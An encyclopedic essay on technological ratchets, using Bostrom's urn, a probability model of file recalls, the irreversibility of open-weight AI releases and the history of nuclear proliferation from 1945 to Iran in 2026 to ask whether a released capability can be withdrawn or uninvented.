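# Technological ratchets: why some capability releases cannot be reversed

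## What a technological ratchet is

A technological ratchet is a process in which a capability is easy to gain or spread but very hard to withdraw. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. Possible examples include nuclear weapons, the published genomes of viruses, encryption software and artificial intelligence models that anyone can download.

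A capability is the practical ability to do something, such as enrich uranium or find flaws in software. A release is any event that puts a capability, or what someone would need to build it, beyond its first holder's control. Publication, sale, leaks and theft all count, because the holder's intentions don't affect what happens next. Diffusion is the spread of the capability to more holders over time.

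A recall is an attempt to withdraw a capability from those who already have it. The term comes from consumer products, but the EU's AI Act now applies it to AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines a recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from the organizations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A measure with one of these aims counts as a recall even if it fails. A car recall usually achieves its aim because an owner who returns a faulty car no longer has it, whereas someone who sends back a file may still have a copy.

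### The ratchet and the urn

The psychologist Michael Tomasello brought the ratchet into the study of culture in the 1990s to describe how human groups keep useful changes made by earlier generations and add to them, which psychologists call cumulative culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the ratchet effect as a metaphor for this process.

This kind of ratchet can slip. *The origins of human cumulative culture*, a review of research on hunter-gatherers, describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all. Such shared knowledge depends on the group staying in touch. In simulations that the review discusses, large and fully connected populations were less likely to lose their culture, while extremely fragmented groups could lose their collective memory. Tomasello's ratchet also concerns things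 people want to keep, whereas a technological ratchet may preserve a capability that most people would gladly get rid of.

The best-known statement of that darker version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. People can take balls out but cannot put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

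Bostrom amends the picture by suggesting that a ball's texture might give a clue to its color, since nobody could sensibly choose which ball to draw if every color came as a complete surprise. He also adds elastic bands between balls, because one invention brings others with it. He replaces the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors, which matters a good deal for ratchets because one prospector's decision to leave a ball alone does not bind the rest. Whether every possible invention eventually arrives is a separate question, which he addresses in his technological completion conjecture. He allows that a dangerous period can end if protective technology arrives, or if a society regresses so far that it can no longer do the dangerous thing.

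*The Innovation Trap*, a 2026 essay in Quillette, makes the broader claim that no one can effectively recall a technology after its release. It lists "deployment without reversal" among four recurring characteristics of technology. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as reversal.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

A release may be irreversible because the knowledge, access, use, or effects persist. These often occur together, but not always.

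Chlorofluorocarbons are industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. As Bostrom notes, governments phased them out through the Montreal Protocol. Chemists still knew how to make them, but most of the use stopped. This is a fair counterexample to the Quillette essay's claim if "recall" means getting people to stop.

Access can also outlast knowledge. Bostrom imagines a civilization that has declined until it can no longer manufacture nuclear weapons but still has a stock of them. Its members could destroy cities with weapons they might not even be able to repair. Access does not have to lead to use, either. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, but none has detonated one in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945.

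A more recent case shows that people can lose access to a technology while the knowledge behind it remains. In 2026, US export controls restricted foreign access to some AI models that an American company offered as an online service. According to a University of Surrey press release (2026), the company could not tell foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. Customers lost access overnight, but the developer still had the models and could restore the service by turning it back on.

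A technology is hardest to give up when much else depends on it. Bostrom thinks a frightened government might conceivably ban glass, but that civilization depends too heavily on metal for eliminating it to be a realistic aim. Finally, a technology's effects can outlast its use. The technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, and they remain extinct even though hardly anyone has hunted with those tools for a very long time.

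Different measures work against each kind of persistence. A treaty may end use, but ending access requires collecting the copies or cutting off something the holders need. Both methods are less effective against knowledge. The definition of a ratchet mainly concerns access, meaning who could use the capability if they chose to, but if the knowledge persists, access can return even after a successful recall.

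### What a capability consists of

How hard a capability release is to reverse depends on what the capability consists of. Most capabilities combine an existence proof, explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and bottleneck inputs.

An existence proof is the knowledge that something can be done. It helps others even when the method stays secret, because they can spend money and years on the problem without fearing that it has no solution. A headline is enough to spread this knowledge, so withholding it means hiding the achievement itself. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment illustrates how hard that can be. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had found in the 1930s that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a nuclear explosion. If he asked colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few would listen, but giving the reason would spread the secret. Even if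 he persuaded the government to shut the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. People could in principle forget that something can be done, but a spectacular demonstration makes that unlikely.

Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down and copy, such as a design, a genome or a piece of code. Copies are exact and easy to make, even for someone who doesn't understand the content. Governments and firms withhold explicit knowledge through classification and trade secrecy, which work until somebody with access decides to disclose it. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Explicit knowledge disappears only if every copy is destroyed and nobody rediscovers it. Independent rediscovery is one reason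 Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another, and that documents do not fully convey, such as a surgeon's skill in operating. It spreads slowly, through apprenticeship and hiring, and normally with the cooperation of someone who already has it. An organization can withhold it by keeping its staff. Of the four ingredients, it is the easiest to lose by accident, because practitioners retire and teams break up. When a skill is spread across a group's members, as the BaYaka's knowledge of plants was, scattering the group may destroy the skill even if every member survives.

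A bottleneck input is a scarce physical thing without which the knowledge is useless. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Unlike knowledge, these materials can't be copied, so states can guard stocks and watch the producers, and a holder who uses up the material or has it seized must get more. The "easy nukes" version of history has no such bottleneck, because broken glass would still be everywhere after the authorities confiscated the window panes.

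Scarcity can fade, though. Bostrom argues against research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because any process that needs less energy or a smaller plant would weaken a barrier to proliferation. People disagree about where AI belongs on this scale. The Quillette essay accepts that AI depends on advanced chips and data centers, but argues that these circulate far more freely than fissile material and are easier to hide. That comparison seems right, but chips may still be a constraint, since an input can be much easier to get than plutonium and still be too expensive for most people who want it.

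### Why copying and recall are unequal

A capability that consists of explicit knowledge spreads whenever one holder makes a copy, but recalling it requires reaching every copy. This becomes harder as the copies multiply.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a file, and all of them receive a request to delete it. Suppose also that each complies with 99% probability, independently of the others. That is a remarkably obedient population. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

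0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. On average ten copies survive, and any one of the ten holders can supply the other 990 again. In general, if *n* holders each delete with probability *q*, the chance of complete success is *q*^*n*. With *q* at 99%, ten holders give a 90% chance of complete success and a hundred holders give 37%. Even odds run out at 69 holders. For even odds with 1,000 holders, each would have to be about 99.93% reliable, failing roughly once in 1,400 times.

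The same calculation applies to keeping a secret in the first place. If each of 1,000 people who know it has an independent 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that it stays secret is again 4 in 100,000. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step alone, the probability that at least one of them takes it tends toward certainty as their number grows. This can happen without malice, because among people with the same goals and different judgments, the one who most underestimates the harm may be the one who acts. Bostrom and his coauthors named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

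The example's assumptions can make a recall look harder or easier than it is. The most important assumption is that each holder's decision is independent of the others. If all 1,000 people reach the file through one hosting company and none has saved a copy, a single deletion removes it for everyone, so a 99% reliable company gives the recall a 99% chance of success. In other cases 99% is far too high, because a recall can't be made without showing holders that the file is worth having, and some will keep it for that reason. The calculation also assumes that the number of holders stays at 1,000, but people may keep copying the file during the recall.

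Counting surviving copies misleads more seriously when a copy is useless by itself. If ten sets of bomb blueprints survive a recall but their holders have no fissile material, the recall has failed, yet the holders still cannot build a bomb. Even if every copy vanishes, a competent team that knows the technology is possible may rebuild it.

An incomplete recall can still be useful. In the example, it cuts the number of holders by 99%, from 1,000 to ten. How much this helps depends on how many holders it takes to do serious harm. If harm grows with the number of holders, removing 990 of them prevents most of it, at least until the remaining holders pass the file on. If a single holder is enough for a catastrophe, the recall may achieve very little. Bostrom treats a similar problem by assuming that, when nobody knows how many ill-disposed people a disaster would require, each order of magnitude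 is about equally likely. He concludes that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Under the same assumption, if the required number of holders is between one and 1,000, halving the 1,000 holders cuts the risk by a tenth, while reducing them to ten cuts it by two thirds. These figures depend on the assumption, but they suggest that a recall can be worth attempting even if it fails the strict test.

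### Training, weights, and open and closed models

AI models need some explanation, because training one is hard in ways that copying one is not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build today's general-purpose models by deep learning. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between neurons has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Programmers set up a procedure that adjusts the weights in response to mistakes, rather than writing rules for the model to follow.

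To train a language model, developers give it a piece of text and have it predict what comes next. Training software then measures the error and adjusts each weight very slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights contain patterns of grammar, fact and reasoning that no one put in by hand. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The same weights therefore hold much of what the finished model can do and some of its safeguards.

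Producing that list takes large amounts of data, skilled staff and compute, the calculation that specialized chips perform. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training uses explicit knowledge, a good deal of tacit knowledge and a bottleneck input. It produces a file, and anyone who gets the file can skip the training, although running the model still takes some compute.

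What outsiders can do with a model depends on whether they get that file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in a user's text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden procedure may include more than one model, as well as filters on the input and output. The paper defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

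"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can run and modify the model but could not reproduce it. These users are somewhat like Bostrom's declining civilization with its ready-made bombs, in that they hold a capability they could not build themselves, but a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied.

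*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several advantages of open weights: users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. But the developer cannot take the model away from a criminal any more than from a hospital. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up several options, including detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

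A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but there is little disagreement that published weights cannot be recalled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a model's risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after its weights are released, and the *International AI Safety Report* also holds that developers cannot recall open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers who mean to publish weights examine the risks before training starts, because they cannot revise their choices about data and design in copies that other people already hold.

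## How the atomic bomb spread from one state to nine

In July 1945 the United States was the only state that could make an atomic bomb; today eight others also have nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the US wartime bomb program, took about three years and $2 billion. By mid-August 1945 the US government had itself released two of the capability's ingredients. Destroying Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible, and an official history published six days later gave them a good deal of explicit knowledge.

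### What the United States revealed in 1945

Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could be built, so scientists anywhere no longer had to argue that one was feasible. The Americans, who had no such proof, started slowly. *The Less Apparent Component*, Dennis's study of nuclear know-how for the CIA's journal, describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, set up three scientific committees. Only when the third concluded that a weapon was feasible within a reasonable time did Bush ask President Roosevelt for a full-scale effort to find out.

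The news had an effect within days at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence was secretly recording ten captured German scientists. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, had worked on uranium during the war and at first refused to believe the bomb was atomic. About a week later he gave the others a lecture on how it must have worked and got much of it right. Years of German research had not taken them that far. Few other people could have done the same, since these were expert physicists who also had newspaper reports to work from.

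The official history was *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted it partly to restrict project scientists to discussing only what it contained. It explained the underlying physics, much of which had appeared in journals before the war, and described the methods the project had tried for producing bomb material. Its most useful disclosure may have been which methods had worked, because a second country could then skip the rest. As Dennis notes, though, it covered the uranium bomb at some length and the plutonium bomb hardly at all. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets.

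A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in Russian early in 1946. By then American officials had tried to withdraw one remark, about a problem in running plutonium reactors, by leaving it out of the Princeton University Press edition. The attempt failed because the Soviet translators also had the first version and put the remark back.

### The Soviet copy

Soviet intelligence was following the project well before Hiroshima. Its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In 1945 he passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Smyth Report had left out. Soviet leaders told their scientists to copy that design rather than risk one of their own, and the scientists tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

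Groves had expected a Soviet bomb to take as long as twenty years. He was counting on a shortage of uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had been trying to buy up since 1944, but the Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. It is harder to say how much the spying contributed, but the historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it saved a year or two. The stolen documents spared Soviet designers some wrong turns. Dennis points out that the Soviet Union still had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

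Britain had an even better start, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Fuchs returned with them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off American help, but the British kept the knowledge they already had. They still had to rebuild much of the project themselves, and they tested their first bomb in 1952.

### The nine states

The order in which the other states got the bomb depends on what counts as having it. Israel has never confirmed that it has one, and India and Pakistan could probably have built weapons well before they deployed any. The table lists states by first known test, except for Israel, which is placed where most historians put it.

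| State | First known test | Notable outside help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | British and Canadian partners, refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Espionage at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Part in the Manhattan Project |
| France | 1960 | Some scientists' wartime work in Canada |
| China | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment until about 1960 |
| Israel | None confirmed; probably armed by 1967 | French reactor |
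| India | 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water |
| Pakistan | 1998; probably able to build a bomb in the 1980s | European centrifuge designs, Chinese assistance |
| North Korea | 2006 | Soviet training, Pakistani centrifuge technology |

South Africa also built weapons, but it dismantled them in the early 1990s.

The first five states acquired the atomic bomb within 19 years of one another. The next four took another 42 years, and no other state has acquired it in the 20 years since. The bomb has spread very slowly, given that its basic physics has been public since 1945.

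Nearly every state in the table had foreign help, but *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful programs almost always relied on a country's own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad, often on peaceful nuclear projects. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to new nuclear programs. That exodus never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had programs at the time. Carrigan thinks officials should have watched for arriving students as well as for scientists leaving Russia.

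### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave. By early 1964 four states had the bomb and China was about to become the fifth, so officials wanted to know how hard it would be for an "nth" country to build one. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, picked three young physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one that would give a small nation real influence abroad.

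The physicists could use only unclassified sources. They started in the university library and found much material there from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for spreading civilian nuclear energy. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing and sent the description through an intermediary to weapons designers whose names they never learned. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists also set off a few controlled explosions and ran computer models on punch cards.

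The three physicists submitted their bomb design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. Before anyone told them whether it would work, the Pentagon sent them to lecture on it at government agencies and laboratories. After the last briefing, a Livermore weapons designer said that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. One of the three, David Dobson, later said that their great advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists was knowing that a bomb could work.

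Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. That is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but it applies only to design. The three physicists never had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, shape it into parts, hide a program from foreign intelligence or persuade a government to fund one. No one built their device, and even Livermore's first two test devices fizzled in the 1950s, although its staff had all the classified designs from Los Alamos. The physicists also had help that an nth country would lack, because the anonymous designers could tell them the result of an experiment without anyone performing it. The exercise is good evidence that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by 1967, but it provides almost no evidence about the other barriers.

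### The hydrogen bomb article

Twelve years later, in 1979, the government went to court to protect a design secret. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the main idea of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his account to show that nuclear secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate. The Department of Energy saw the draft and asked the magazine to remove the technical parts, but the editors refused.

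The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen using public sources. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication. He acknowledged that this was a serious restriction on the press, but wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

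The court order applied only to *The Progressive*, and other people went looking for the secret during the appeal. One researcher found a highly sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, described his own version of the design in a long letter to a US senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

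The lawsuit probably made matters worse for the government. Morland's article had been one amateur's guess, but by going to court, officials revealed that the guess was close enough to worry them, and the publicity led more people to join the search. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faced the same difficulty.

Nobody has shown that the article helped any state build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb as its trigger, so the description was useless to anyone who could not already make an atomic bomb. The few governments that could make one had their own weapons scientists.

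### Why material mattered more than design

The Manhattan Project's spending is rough evidence that most of the difficulty lay in producing fissile material. More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs.

To get the material for a bomb, a state has to build and run industrial plants. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and because it is chemically the same as the rest, separating it takes a large and delicate industrial effort. The alternative is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel.

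These plants are also easier to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, where it is hard to observe, but producing the material takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. International monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites.

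### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The gas centrifuge weakened this barrier. It separates uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and it uses far less electricity than the giant plants of the 1940s. A centrifuge plant can be small enough to hide. A group of captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union developed the design that most later programs built on. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956 and then rebuilt the machine in the United States, largely from memory. His 1960 account of that work was still circulating decades later, and Carrigan notes that it helped Iraqi scientists with their centrifuges.

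Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts, and Pakistan based its enrichment program on them. China also helped, reportedly giving Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this gift hardly sped Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

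From the late 1980s Khan and his suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He was now supplying more than documents. Dennis describes the offer to Libya as a turnkey system, meaning Libya would receive the whole production line ready to use. A state could now buy much of what had made the bottleneck so hard to pass. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

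Closing Khan's network was easier than recovering what it had sold. Libya handed over its equipment and bomb drawings, but Swiss investigators found electronic copies of weapon designs on the computers of a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government had those files shredded, but nobody knows how many other copies the network's members had made.

### Did the controls work?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, thinks that governments have relied too much on controlling technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examines centrifuge development in 20 countries and finds that most of the successful programs had no foreign assistance. The early machines were simple by modern standards. A small team with ordinary engineering skills could develop one, using tools and materials too common for export controls to block. If such machines are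 good enough for a weapons program, a determined state does not need Khan or anyone like him. Kemp concludes that few states have nuclear weapons because few wanted them, and that policy should focus on states' motives.

His evidence makes it hard to believe that export controls alone could stop a capable state. But building a working centrifuge is much easier than building a plant that produces enough material for a weapon. Libya bought centrifuges but never got a plant running. Iraq had foreign designs and experts but had only reached the prototype stage when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program. Even imperfect controls can help, because a state that has to build everything itself or buy through front companies takes longer, which gives others time to find out and apply pressure. The United States used such pressure to stop weapons efforts in South Korea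 in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s.

Motives and controls are also less separate than Kemp's conclusion suggests, since a state may lose interest in a bomb because of the penalties for seeking one. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that American sanctions laws of the 1970s had this effect. States that depended on the United States mostly stopped launching weapons programs, and those that went ahead tended to have less to lose from sanctions. This kind of success is easy to miss because the deterred states never start a program.

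The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is hard to judge. Of the four most recent nuclear states, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea withdrew before testing. That might mean the treaty restrains its members, or that states intending to build a bomb stay out. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret program until 1991. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Still, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although dozens could have built them, including Germany and Japan. Some combination of reluctance, alliances, pressure and inspections has kept the number low.

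Allison and Herzog doubt that this will last. They worry that AI models could supply some of the expertise that nuclear programs used to need people for, while inspection agencies improve only in bursts, usually after a crisis. Their relative advantage index subtracts the world's ability to detect a nuclear program from a would-be nuclear state's ability to hide it. They start the ability to hide at 20 and the ability to detect at 50, which gives −30, an advantage to the detectors. The ability to hide then grows along an S-shaped curve, while detection rises in steps. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the balance could tip, so they can't be used to predict when it will.

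### Iran

The most forceful recent attempt to take a nuclear capability away from a state, Iran, is still in progress. Iran's enrichment program grew from centrifuge designs and parts that the Khan network sold it. Iran calls the program peaceful, but Newsday reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organized weapons program until 2003. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran partly reversed its enrichment program by shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad and putting about two thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran rebuilt its stock of enriched uranium.

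The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg by 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg at a purity of up to 60% (weapons-grade uranium is about 90% pure). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again as part of a wider war. In satellite images, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, one of the enrichment sites, and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water for reactors.

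The attacks seem to have stopped production. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites Iranian officials who said the country was no longer enriching uranium because of the damage. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). But the agency has no inspectors at those sites, so it has to judge largely from outside.

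Bombing an enrichment plant doesn't destroy uranium that has already been moved elsewhere. The IAEA says it can't provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Shafaq News reports that the stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Before the war, some of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, and early in 2026 the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) reports that by June Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at access points to seal the uranium in. This makes the uranium harder to seize, but presumably also harder for Iran to use.

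The state of Iran's enrichment equipment is also uncertain. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, and inspectors were due to visit on the day of the attack. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges the country has. An earlier IAEA report (2025) explains that the agency lost track of centrifuge production after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022, and that the record cannot be restored.

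Knowledge is the part of a nuclear programme least vulnerable to attack. In a CBS interview shortly after the first strikes, IAEA head Grossi said of Iran's nuclear expertise that "you cannot disinvent this". An Iranian official made the same point in Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026), though Grossi lacks the Iranian state broadcaster's motive to play down the damage. Killing scientists removes some experience, perhaps a good deal if they were key experts. But Iran has been training its own scientists for decades, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds more at its reactor sites. Carrigan warned in 2007 that if the world cut off a country's supply of material, people with the right knowledge could make more.

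Negotiators have therefore concentrated on the uranium and the machines. A June 2026 memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending it abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In October, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war (Murphy, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026).

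Inspections have gone no better. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how to resume them, but Iran canceled the agreement that November. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026). In November 2026, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

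## Nuclear skills that were lost, and whether a weapon can be uninvented

Grossi said that nobody could disinvent Iran's nuclear expertise, and many people believe the same about nuclear weapons in general. The University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this view is partly wrong. They accepted that textbook physics and published designs would survive almost anything, but said that the skills weapons designers learn from experience and from one another can die out.

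### The case for uninvention

The argument rests on the premise that designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge. If all design and testing stopped for two generations and nobody trained successors, the last designers would die, leaving drawings and computer programs but no one who knew from experience how far to trust them. A later team would have to partly reinvent the weapon rather than copy it, learning by trial and error as the first designers did, and this might not be any easier the second time.

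Few people would deny that skills can be lost, so the argument depends on whether weapons work requires such skills. A chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) gives the fullest version of the evidence. Some of it comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists badly underestimated the work of turning fissile material into a bomb. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and an early plan gave the whole laboratory a staff of about 40. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that had looked simple.

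The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said even these only approximated a nuclear explosion. They considered a prediction within 25% of the measured yield pretty good. Designers therefore had to judge when to trust the program, and they estimated that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

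Factories also depended on the designers. When workers scratched or nicked a component, a designer had to decide whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

Some interviewees recalled that when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, several senior staff left and younger colleagues came to trust the computer programs completely. A later underground test showed that the laboratories had seriously underestimated how aging affected some of their weapons.

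Foreign programs had trouble working from documents, too. The British veterans of Los Alamos helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the Nagasaki bomb, but the team ended up changing the design. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master part of its Chinese design.

### Objections to the thesis

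Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress how much they learned from it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact warheads with little margin for error. A heavier, cruder bomb tolerates more error, and the novices in the Nth Country Experiment had produced a credible design.

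The record of foreign programs is ambiguous as well. Most took longer than the Manhattan Project, which looks like evidence of reinvention. But they also had to produce their own fissile material, often with less money, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. As far as the sociologists could establish, every foreign program's first test had succeeded, and they concede that this counts against a strong version of their view. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, did fall well short of its expected yield.)

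Reinvention should also be quicker than invention, because later builders know that the weapon can work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this point, and the history of the hydrogen bomb seems to support it. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, partly because physicists doubted that the early designs could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi offer another possible explanation, that adding the fusion stage takes less tacit knowledge than making the atomic trigger. Both explanations may be right, and neither supports the idea that a weapon can be uninvented.

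Some of the necessary skills also exist outside weapons programs. Reactor engineers know how fissile materials behave, and mining companies and makers of anti-tank weapons employ experts in shaping explosions. A disarmed world with a large nuclear power industry would therefore keep some of these skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that a group that had bought or stolen fissile material might find a shortcut to a crude bomb. They conclude that uninvention would also require control over that material and governments that no longer wanted the weapon.

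How much a country would have to relearn depends on what it wants to build. In 2010, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute asked whether states that had given up nuclear weapons could deter one another by threatening to rebuild them. Some experts, he wrote in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, thought a workforce that had never made or tested a warhead might scarcely be able to rebuild current American ones quickly and reliably. A state that settled for a copy of the Hiroshima bomb would have much less to relearn.

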